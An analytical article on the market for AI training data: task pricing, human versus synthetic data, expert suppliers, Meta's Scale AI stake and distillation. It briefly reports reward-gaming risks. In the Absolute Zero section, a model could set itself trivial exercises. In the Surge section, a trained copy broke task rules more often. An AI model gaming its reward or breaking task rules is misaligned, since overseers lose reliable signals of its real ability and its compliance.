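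A high price does not guarantee that the money reaches an expert. Z Finance describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors, leaving the people at the bottom with 1.5 to 3 yuan (20 to 40 US cents) an item. Suppliers labelled the first 5 per cent carefully and padded out the rest.

Chinese buyers have begun to test the data they buy by training a model with and without it, and suppliers whose data makes no difference can be permanently blacklisted. The tests require computing power, so they make more sense for large orders than for small ones.

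### The case for expensive tasks

Computing power is also part of the argument for paying more for each task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, August 2025) predicted that developers would spend a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. All three authors work for Mechanize, which sells such tasks.

They began with the length of an attempt. A model used about 20,000 tokens on a typical SWE-bench Verified task, but about 100,000 on the newer training tasks they had seen. Attempts were growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens a year later. To price those tokens, they used the $15 per million that xAI charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model, on the grounds that xAI could have sold the computing at that price. With 64 attempts per task,

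500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480.

Developers use the same task in several experiments and training runs. Erdil and colleagues assumed five uses, which brings the total to $2,400. If each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, as in August 2025, the same calculation gives $480, close to the $500 they thought reasonable for a task then.

Erdil and colleagues compare buying cheap training tasks to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. Suppose a developer can choose between a task that costs $100 to write and one that costs $2,400, or 24 times as much. If using either task takes another $2,400 of computing, the totals are $2,500 and $4,800, so the more expensive task costs only 1.92 times as much overall. It is worth buying if the model learns more than 1.92 times as much from it.

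This shows why $100 may be too little, but it doesn't show that writing a task should cost as much as the computing. The right amount depends on how quickly extra spending improves the task. Suppose that a task's usefulness grows with the spending on it raised to the power a, where a is between 0 and 1. If computing costs c per task, a developer with a fixed budget gets the most total usefulness by spending

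w = c × a ÷ (1 − a)

on writing each one. With c = $2,400, the results are:

| a | Gain from doubling the spending on a task | Best amount to spend on writing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | $267 |
| 0.2 | 15% | $600 |
| 0.33 | 26% | $1,200 |
| 0.5 | 41% | $2,400 |

Equal spending is therefore best only if doubling the money spent on a task makes it about 41 per cent more useful. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this, and Erdil and colleagues don't offer one. The formula also leaves out any extra benefit from having many varied tasks, which would favour cheaper tasks.

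But Anthropic's plan gives some support to their general point. At $200 each, $1 billion would buy 5 million tasks, and using them all would take $12 billion of computing at $2,400 a task. That is nearly three times what Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025. At $2,000 each, the same money would buy 500,000 tasks and using them would take $1.2 billion of computing. A developer that wants to spend this much on tasks may have to buy expensive ones, because it lacks the computing power to use millions of cheap ones.

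### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt, the AI researcher who wrote *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), agreed that developers had good reason to spend heavily on environments, but thought Mechanize's price for an average task was at least ten times too high. Greenblatt estimated that each attempt at a hard programming task cost $0.10 to $1 and that a developer might run 100 to 1,000 attempts, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. Mechanize's figures of 64 attempts per use and five uses give 320 attempts, which is within Greenblatt's range, so they disagree about the cost of each attempt, which Mechanize put at $7.50.

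The estimates differ partly because Greenblatt had a wider mix of tasks in mind, many of them shorter. The prices customers pay also include a markup, which Greenblatt thought could easily triple the cost. Removing a threefold markup would cut Mechanize's $2,400 to $800. Mechanize's higher price is reasonable if the developer is turning customers away for lack of computing power, but not if the chips would otherwise have been idle.

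Greenblatt also objected that developers can't expand the production of good tasks as fast as they can buy more computing power. Making tasks depends on finding, training and supervising people, while computing power comes from an industry that already produces it on a huge scale. Greenblatt therefore expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on computing for reinforcement learning, even if spending more would be worthwhile. Suppliers' comments to Barber and Denain are consistent with this. One founder said that only the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality was limiting the company's revenue.

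### How the prediction turned out

The evidence so far suggests that Mechanize's forecast of "a few thousand dollars" was too high for a typical task. Barber and Denain's range, from early 2026, is $200 to $2,000, with a geometric midpoint of about $630. Greenblatt's correction would put the average at a few hundred dollars or less, so the actual cost seems to lie between the two forecasts.

However, Barber and Denain collected their prices about seven months before the deadline, and no comparable survey of American prices has appeared since. The Chinese prices date from November 2026, after the deadline, and even the full workplace recordings cost less than $2,000. But these prices are for a different product in a cheaper market. American developers may now be paying more for their most important tasks.

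Erdil and colleagues also predicted that developers would move from automatically generated tasks and low-paid contractors to full-time experts. In one sign of this shift, Z Finance reports that Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full time. But in January 2026, Kourabi and Patel expected leading developers to be using automated pipelines for programming tasks. Developers appear to be buying expensive tasks as well as continuing to generate cheap ones.

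## Human or machine-made data on the same budget

A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few examples from people or a great many from a model. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent the same amount on each and compared the resulting models. Earlier comparisons had usually used the same number of examples from each source, which hides the difference in price. The people in this experiment were mostly ordinary annotators, so the results apply only indirectly to expert data.

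### What the money bought

The researchers used preference data to train three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks: replying helpfully in a conversation and summarising Reddit posts.

The human examples came from four existing datasets. For helpfulness, the researchers used HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared AI answers under written guidelines; Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset; and SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. For summaries, they used OpenAI's TL;DR dataset. They estimated that similar data would cost $1.30 an example to commission today, based on an earlier project that had paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. Varying this price between $1.00 and $1.60 did not change the conclusions.

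For the synthetic examples, a model with 8 billion parameters played a randomly chosen person, wrote a conversation or a post, and produced two candidate answers. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared the two answers 32 times in random order, and the majority result determined which was preferred. An example cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation, nearly all of it for judging. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67.

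| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The researchers also tested budgets of $200, $300 and $400. They added the $13,000 level for human data because a few hundred examples are not enough to train on properly.

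### Training and scoring

Each model first imitated the preferred answers through supervised fine-tuning. It then went through direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The method gives each answer the score

β × ln(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability after fine-tuning),

with β set to 0.1. The two scores go into the formula that reward models use to predict a judge's choice, and training adjusts the model to make the recorded choice more probable. Suppose the preferred answer has become twice as likely since fine-tuning and the rejected one half as likely. Their scores are 0.069 and −0.069, so the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.139)), or about 53 per cent. Training therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart.

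The researchers tested each model on 2,048 new requests. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each answer with the one that people had preferred in the original dataset. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's answer. Two of the researchers also judged 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time and with the AI judge 72 and 76 per cent of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time, so the summarisation results depend on judgments about which careful readers often disagree.

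### Results

Most of the gains from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent at the $1,000 level, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. Every synthetic example came from the same small generator and the same judge, so the later ones probably added little that the models hadn't already learned.

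By contrast, up to $1,000 of human data from HelpSteer3 hardly improved the models, but $13,000 of it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, though not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 72 per cent with synthetic data and 59 per cent with $13,000 of human data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41 per cent before training to 20 per cent after 230 human examples, and it needed about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to recover. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the small dataset damaged a skill that Qwen already had.

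Some of the synthetic data's lead on helpfulness may come from its resemblance to the test. The researchers modelled the synthetic conversations on Anthropic's dataset, which also supplied the test questions, and filtered them to similar lengths, while HelpSteer3's examples are nearly six times as long. But resemblance cannot explain the whole lead, because training on Anthropic's own human data produced worse results than training on HelpSteer3.

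SHP was much worse than either and left all three models below their untrained level, so human data can evidently be worse than no training at all. In SHP, a Reddit comment counts as better if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post, but people also vote for jokes and for comments they happen to see. The researchers kept only four serious question-and-answer forums and pairs with a clear difference in votes, but the results were still poor.

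Mixing human and synthetic data did not help. The researchers spent 95 to 99 per cent of a $13,000 budget on human examples and the rest on synthetic ones. No mixture had a higher average win rate than the better of the two sources alone, and Llama wrote worse summaries with mixed data than with either source. However, synthetic data is so cheap that, for helpfulness, the mixture with 95 per cent of spending on human data contained about 64,000 synthetic examples and only 9,500 human ones. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a few human examples, chosen to correct particular weaknesses, would improve the best results achievable with synthetic data.

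### From crowdworkers to experts

Expert prices make it harder for human data to compete with machine-made data on the same budget. At $200 a task, the bottom of the range Barber and Denain heard, $13,000 buys 65 tasks. Each task would have to be as useful as about 150 of the crowdworkers' comparisons.

Other features of the experiment favoured the machine-made data. Replying politely and summarising a Reddit post need no specialist knowledge, so an 8-billion-parameter generator could produce reasonable examples. Lambert says preference training mostly changes a model's style and improves its ability less. An AI judge can assess style fairly well, but it may miss a mistake that only a specialist would notice. The small scale could have affected the result in either direction, since a stronger generator might have produced better synthetic data and larger models might have learned more from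 the human examples.

The main argument for paying experts is that they supply information the generating model lacks. The model can only recombine what it has learned, and a judge that selects among its outputs is limited in the same way. If neither has learned that two drugs are dangerous together, a pharmacist can add that fact to the training data, but generating more examples will not.

A developer may be able to find missing facts in documents that experts have already written. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* describes a 2026 project in which a model turned 178 official clinical protocols into paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles, and questions with answers. Commissioned experts have a stronger advantage where nobody has written the knowledge down, such as which omission in a report would worry an experienced doctor.

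### Comparisons in medicine, law, finance and code

Few published experiments compare the same model trained on expert data and on machine-made data. The closest is the medical study in which Gunjal and colleagues found that physicians' rubrics worked about as well in training as rubrics a model wrote from reference answers. Nobody appears to have published an equally direct test in law, finance or programming.

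Developers of medical models already generate training data on a large scale, including about 10 million rows for *MedPsy* (2026), a family of small medical models. In *SAGE* (2026), a model learned more from generated medical questions than from the human-curated training sets of three medical benchmarks. But those sets were not designed to teach language models, and the generated answers came with full explanations, which may have mattered more than whether a person or a machine wrote them.

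In another medical experiment, a model trained on synthetic data learned to recognise the right conditions but not when to leave a diagnosis code out. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) describes the model, which learned to assign standard codes from invented patient charts. Clinical experts checked the codes on 100 charts. The model found 86 to 93 per cent of the codes they accepted, depending on how detailed the codes were, but only 32 to 40 per cent of the codes it assigned were on the experts' list.

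*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) compares two ways of generating questions about German law. On one set of open questions, Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, scored 38.7 before training, 41.8 after training on ordinary generated questions, and 54.5 after training on generated questions graded by difficulty. Training on the ordinary questions lowered another model's score by up to 7.6 points. The paper has no lawyer-written set for comparison, but the gap between the two synthetic sets shows that the value of synthetic data can depend heavily on how it is generated.

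*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics without training a model on them. AI judges had to choose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs, covering programming, science, safety and general conversation. The same judge was about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with rubrics it wrote itself. The researchers picked difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

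This seems to conflict with the finding that machine-written medical rubrics can match those of physicians, but the judges in RubricBench wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone. Gunjal and colleagues' machine-written rubrics also did worse without a reference answer. *RubricRAG* (2026) also reports that model-written rubrics for medical questions captured the general aim but missed clinical details found in human-written ones.

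### What suppliers' experiments add

Surge AI has published two further experiments with its own data. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 expert-written requests, such as drafting a business document or a schedule under many conditions. Each request had a rubric of 10 to 40 criteria. On new requests of the same kind, the share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9 to 73.4 per cent, almost the same as a model about 60 times larger without this training.

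On AdvancedIF, an outside test of following instructions, the trained model gained 8.4 points. In an earlier project that used human-written requests with machine-written rubrics, the model had gained 6.7. The two projects used different models and training methods, and Surge AI's researchers call the comparison "suggestive rather than controlled". The researchers also ran their training only once.

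In the second experiment, described in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained separate copies of an NVIDIA model on five expert-built datasets covering programming, complicated instructions, office tools, charts, and documents. Scores on 12 tests rose by 4.5 to 13.8 points, though one of the programming gains was small enough to be due to chance. The score on another programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, did not improve. This experiment also had no copy trained on synthetic tasks.

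The researchers also compared what the models did before and after training. In one finance task, a user asked the model to send statements to customers with unpaid balances, following the company's "standard statement distribution policy". The untrained model never opened the inbox, where a manager's message set a minimum balance, and it sent one statement it should have withheld. The copy trained on office tasks read the message first and sent only the correct statement. Across the office test, the share of tasks in which the model never opened the inbox or Slack fell from 74.3 to 41.2 per cent.

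The copy trained only on questions about PDF documents also improved on the office test, by 8.0 points, although it broke the tasks' rules more often than before. The experts had apparently taught these models to look for information before acting. That habit is valuable, but teaching it is different from supplying rare knowledge, and a model might be able to write tasks that teach it too. None of these experiments tested whether a model could.

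### A thousand carefully chosen examples

Developers can also save money by choosing a small amount of existing material well. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 examples to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly from mathematics competitions and examinations, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two existing models could solve, which left 24,496. Most of the final 1,000 came from this group. They spread their choices over 50 subjects and favoured questions that had needed long reasoning.

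Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. It cost a few tens of dollars, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), excluding the cost of producing the 59,000 Gemini answers from which the training set was chosen. The table compares the chosen set with a thousand random answers and with the whole collection. AIME and MATH500 test mathematics, and GPQA Diamond tests science.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
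|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 chosen | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the chosen set's lead over the random one is four problems, and the full collection's lead over the chosen set is one.

Only 53.6 per cent of the thousand chosen examples had correct answers, so the model evidently learned more about how to work through a problem than about mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues think that pretraining had already exposed the model to a great deal of reasoning, and that the examples activated this ability. If so, a small set would help a model much less if it lacked the necessary knowledge. More examples can still help, since DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on 800,000 examples and reached 72.6 per cent on AIME.

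The thousand examples also depended on other people's work. Teachers and mathematicians had written the questions, and the reasoning came from a stronger model, a source that the developer of the strongest model doesn't have.

Small datasets can work in reinforcement learning too, and experts don't have to write them. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 to 3,000 items with machine-written rubrics beat systems trained on roughly ten times as much data.

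### Models that write their own tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model without any outside questions. The model invents programming exercises and then tries to solve them, while Python runs the code and checks the answers.

Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program removes duplicates from a list and adds up what remains, so that the input [2, 2, 5] gives 7. The model may have to predict the 7, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Running the program produces the answer key, so nobody has to supply one.

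A model that earned points only for correct answers could set itself trivial exercises. Zhao and colleagues therefore reward the model separately for writing useful ones. If it solves an exercise in a fraction p of its attempts, the reward for having written that exercise is

1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1.

An exercise that the model attempts eight times scores 0.875 if the model solves it once, 0.125 if it solves it seven times, and 0 if it always or never solves it. Buyers of expert tasks similarly want tasks that the model can solve but rarely does.

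This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics tests by 15.2 points, although the model had practised only on code. Across mathematics and coding, the method's best result was 1.8 points above those of earlier models that had used tens of thousands of human-curated problems. Larger models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this stage, since the models had already learned from human text and code in pretraining.

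Later systems have extended the method. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes Agent0, which writes tasks that require tools. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) presents OPT-Zero, which invents problems such as finding the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements and uses an existing mathematical solver to check the results. It averaged 81.6 per cent on six tests, or 75.1 per cent when only its problem-solving half was trained. It beat most methods that rely on outside data, but adding a small amount of such data improved it further, so problems the model had not invented helped even with an automatic check.

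Self-written tasks work much less reliably without a check. The survey cites research in which training collapsed unless developers both filtered the tasks and tied the reward to something outside the model. *J-Zero* (2026) uses a model as the judge, which could extend the method beyond code and mathematics. But *MetaRubric* (2026) found that AI judges often gave high marks for information that an answer did not contain. Correcting one such mark could change whether training encouraged or discouraged the answer.

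A developer can run a Python program to confirm that it returns 7, or use a solver to confirm that a delivery plan is the cheapest available. These tools can't check whether a contract protects the client or a diagnosis fits the patient, so a developer who has a model write tasks in law or medicine still needs a lawyer or doctor to check the grading.

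## Meta, Scale AI and the concentration of training data

Most developers buy expert data from the same few suppliers. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of one of them, Scale AI, whose customers included Meta's rivals Google and OpenAI.

### What Meta bought

The shares carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and the price values Scale at more than $29 billion. The company was worth $13.8 billion before the deal, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). At that valuation, 49 per cent would have cost about $6.8 billion, so Meta paid roughly $7.5 billion extra.

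Meta probably paid much of the extra to hire Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, who left to run Meta's new superintelligence lab and took about ten employees with him. How much data Meta got is less clear. Semafor described the investment as partly an advance payment for data collection, but Weinberg, in *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake*, reported that the cash would go to Scale's existing shareholders, who don't produce the data. Both reports appeared before the deal was final. Afterwards, in the Scale website post *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) confirmed only that the agreement would extend Meta's commercial relationship with the company.

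### What a supplier knows about its customers

Suppose a developer orders 5,000 tasks in which a model must build a financial forecast in a spreadsheet, and accepts only tasks that its newest model fails. The supplier can judge how good that model is by how hard its experts find it to write tasks the model fails. The rubrics show what the developer counts as a good answer, and the deadline suggests when training will start. If the developer then triples the order, the first batch probably worked. A rival with this information could order similar tasks and avoid repeating the developer's failed experiments.

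Scale's customers feared exposing their research priorities and product plans in this way, according to Storyboard18, which cites Reuters. Lennon and Levinson promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to customers' confidential information. Meta has no votes in Scale, which makes the promise easier to keep, but the promise can't cover what Wang and the employees who followed him to Meta already knew.

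### Who left, and how Scale has fared

Google was Scale's largest customer. It spent about $150 million there in 2024, 17 per cent of the $870 million in revenue that Scale reports for that year. According to Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), Google had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, but within days of news of the Meta deal it was planning to leave and talking to Scale's competitors.

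OpenAI left Scale too, though the Meta deal may not have been the main reason. Metz (2025) reports in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI's finance chief had just said the company planned to keep working with Scale. A spokesperson then said OpenAI was already winding down the work because it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could provide. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

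Other suppliers quickly took the business. OpenAI was relying more on newer ones such as Mercor, according to Metz's source. ARPU, citing Reuters, reports that Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue and that demand at Handshake tripled overnight. These claims came from sellers in the initial excitement, but Mercor's later growth suggests they were right about the demand.

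In July 2025, Scale laid off about 200 employees (14 per cent of its staff) and 500 contractors, according to *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025). Jason Droege, who had replaced Wang, wrote in a memo quoted by The American Bazaar that the company hoped to "win back customers that have slowed down work with us".

Scale's revenue nevertheless grew to just under $1 billion in 2025. Forbes reports that Droege shifted investment from labelling towards building AI applications for companies such as Cisco and Ernst & Young. The revenue total covers both businesses, so revenue from data may have fallen. Dina (2026) reports in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that applications are on track to overtake data within 18 months.

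When it appointed deSouza in July 2026, Scale AI (2026) said both businesses were gaining customers. In December it cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves leading AI developers. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, still lists OpenAI and Google among that team's customers, so Scale may have kept or regained some of their business.

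Meta's purchase hurt Scale more than it hurt Meta's rivals, who could order data from other suppliers. A developer that wants to keep data away from its competitors has better options than buying a supplier.

### Paying for exclusive rights

Two founders of environment startups independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. At an ordinary price of $500 per task, a developer would pay $500,000 for 1,000 tasks if the supplier could resell them, and $2 million to $2.5 million for the same tasks if the supplier could not. The developer would pay the extra $1.5 million to $2 million only to keep the tasks from its rivals.

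The multiple makes sense for the seller. A supplier that could have sold the batch to five developers for $500,000 each gives up $2 million in other sales by selling it to one. Because there are so few bulk buyers, the exclusive price is close to what they would have paid in total.

Only rich developers can afford many exclusive deals, but they get fewer tasks for their money. At these prices, $10 million buys 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive tasks, while a follower could buy the same number of non-exclusive ones for $2 million to $2.5 million. The contract also covers particular tasks rather than the whole subject, so the follower can order similar ones elsewhere. Exclusivity protects a developer most where very few people can write the tasks.

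Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. Most had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers, and most sold under exclusive contracts. Anthropic was often a new company's first customer and sometimes advised it on how to build environments. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants many competing suppliers to push prices down. If that works, prices will probably fall for its rivals too.

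### Doing the work in-house

A developer can also hire experts itself. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, according to Kourabi and Patel, and xAI has hired what it calls AI tutors since it launched.

Doing the work in-house keeps a developer's priorities secret and avoids paying a supplier's margin. At Mercor's 2026 margin, a developer that directly employed an expert earning $80 an hour would save up to $39 an hour, minus its own costs for recruiting and supervision. Developers also know some subjects, such as AI research, better than any supplier does. But they have to pay in-house staff even in weeks when they need no tasks, so in-house work suits large developers with steady demand. Smaller developers still need suppliers, which can staff a new project much faster than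 a small developer could hire.

Owning nearly half of Scale has evidently not given Meta all the expert work it wanted, and Meta has found in-house work difficult. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reports that a year after buying into Scale, Meta drafted some of its best engineers into labelling data. The 6,500-person Applied AI unit was in open revolt, and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". That same month, Meta paused a programme that collected data from its employees for AI training after they objected on privacy grounds, according to IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026).

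### Products whose users supply the data

Some companies get useful data from their customers for free. A programmer who asks a coding tool for a change may accept the result, edit it or throw it away. If the customer's terms allow it, the company can save the request, the code and some indication of whether the answer worked.

Cursor, a startup that made an AI code editor, was an early example. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Johannes Hagemann says Cursor used the editor itself as the training environment for its Composer 1 model, so the model practised with the same tools it would have when working for customers. Kourabi and Patel think user data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, another coding tool, to train competitive models without a leading developer's resources. User data therefore gives an advantage to companies with popular products,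 which may be fairly small. But a better model attracts more users, who supply more data, so an early lead can grow.

Google has the largest potential supply of training data. It owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it doesn't need to build copies of them for training, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use the apps. Kourabi and Patel expected Google to train its Gemini models on this behaviour eventually, and thought internal politics would delay it more than technical problems would.

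The owner of a product can also keep other developers out. Google has tightened its limits on automated access to services like Gmail, which makes those services harder to copy as training environments. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. Benchling, which makes software for biologists, has instead partnered with Anthropic, and Shopify and Stripe have partnered with OpenAI. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help create environments or tasks, though the two don't know the terms of the partnerships.

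User data is still less reliable than it may seem, because a programmer can accept code that breaks a month later. Acceptance may be as poor a guide to quality as Reddit votes were in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment. The companies whose work would be most valuable to learn from are also the most likely to forbid an AI developer to keep any of it.

### The argument that private data will protect the leaders

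In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will DePue argues that leading models have been so alike because developers trained them on substantially the same internet. Computing power didn't set them apart either, since everyone buys the same chips. DePue expects models to diverge now that each developer is collecting its own data, and calls data "a major moat" because a rival will not be able to catch up just by buying more chips.

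This rests on a belief that the dataset largely determines what a model can do, while the model's design and the computing power used to train it determine how efficiently it learns. DePue also expects the last pieces of data to be the most valuable, because a company whose model can do 99 per cent of a job still has to employ someone for the rest. A dataset that adds the final 1 per cent could be worth far more than an earlier one that improved the model by the same amount.

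DePue's main evidence is that OpenAI has pulled ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity, which DePue attributes to focused work on data in each field. But in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then overtook it. Private data may have produced both jumps, but if so, it did not keep either company ahead for long. DePue also credits dedicated research teams, whose contribution is hard to separate from that of the data they collected.

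Computing power is also somewhat harder to buy than the argument requires. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that supply was tight in spring 2026 and that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent that year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent computing power from its competitor xAI. A developer without that kind of money would have trouble catching up even if it had all of Anthropic's data.

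One reader replied to DePue that scarce data strengthens its owner, often a bank, hospital or publisher. The reader wrote that some publishers that sold OpenAI training rights in 2023 and 2024 now regret it because they value their archives more highly. The reader suggested that models could keep learning while in use inside a customer's systems, without sending anything back to the developer. Private data would then protect the customer's business without giving the developer a lasting advantage.

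Another reader pointed out that a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after a single electric shock, so future models may need far less data than current ones. DePue anticipates this point in the essay, arguing that a more efficient model still could not learn a procedure that nobody has written down.

### Suppliers with many customers

Suppliers have a strong reason to sell the same tasks to more than one buyer, because a second sale costs them almost nothing. They also reuse what they learn about recruiting experts and building graders, even when a contract forbids them to resell the tasks.

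Some of their customers are in China. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge AI sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that its environments did much to improve two of their 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They cite no contract, but their view fits the Forbes estimate that Chinese developers spend heavily on American data. Two people with knowledge of Mercor's plans told The Information that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese developers as customers. A company that depends on a few American buyers has an interest in finding others. Meanwhile, Chinese investors are trying to build local suppliers that can undercut the American ones.

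A lab following the leaders can benefit without matching their budgets. Surge AI's tasks for Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, would cost a few million dollars at most.

### Open environments

Prime Intellect, a startup that sells tools and computing power for training models, runs a public collection called the Environments Hub. Anyone can contribute an environment or download one. Will Brown of Prime Intellect compares it to GitHub, where programmers build on one another's code.

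Prime Intellect also offers bounties for new environments. Barber and Denain list some based on well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and AI research problems. Most cover subjects with plenty of public material. Someone who wants to train a model on insurance claims will probably have to pay an insurance expert.

Quality is another limit. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many environments are useless because people often use AI to put together a buggy copy of a website. The Hub helps newcomers get started, but the leaders can download anything on it too, so it doesn't take away an advantage they have paid for. Using a free task also still takes computing power.

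### Distillation

Distillation gives a follower a cheaper way to benefit from the leader's spending. The follower sends a large set of requests to the leader's model as an ordinary paying customer, discards answers that fail a check, and trains its own model to imitate the rest. Those answers reflect what the leader spent on experts, including on data it bought exclusively.

A rough calculation shows how much this can save. DeepSeek once used 800,000 examples to teach a smaller model to reason. If each answer is 10,000 tokens long and the leader charges $15 per million tokens, 800,000 answers cost

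800,000 × 10,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $120,000.

Buying the same number of tasks from experts at $200 each would cost $160 million. The follower gets less for its money, though. It has the leader's answers but not the graders or environments, so it must find its own to continue with reinforcement learning. It also learns only from the requests it sends.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using model output to build competing models.

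Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). The technique is standard, but that doesn't address the complaint that companies broke terms they had agreed to. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

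The second view fits better with what the developers have published. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on the model's own attempts at coding tasks from GitHub, and distillation cannot explain what it learned from them. But a founder told Barber and Denain that developers trailing the leaders tend to be more interested in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. Answers copied from a stronger model are most useful for fine-tuning.

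### How far behind the followers are

The quality of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a reasonable measure of how well the leading companies' data protects their lead. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged models like DeepSeek's to be "not too far behind in quality". In December the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still only some months behind the best closed models. Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

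A gap of months suggests that private data has not yet kept followers from staying close. The leaders are still not easy to catch, though, and 20 points is a large difference to someone who needs the code to work. Most of these comparisons come from coding, where public repositories supply free tasks and tests. If private data creates a lasting advantage, it should appear first in work that leaves little public record, such as processing insurance claims, which few public benchmarks cover.

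Meta owned nearly half of Scale and had made large investments in chips, but in May 2026 Epoch AI still described it as spending heavily to catch up. At the end of 2025 Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, while OpenAI was using about 1.7 million. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users, so its AI lab probably had less computing power than OpenAI.

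### Separating data from computing power

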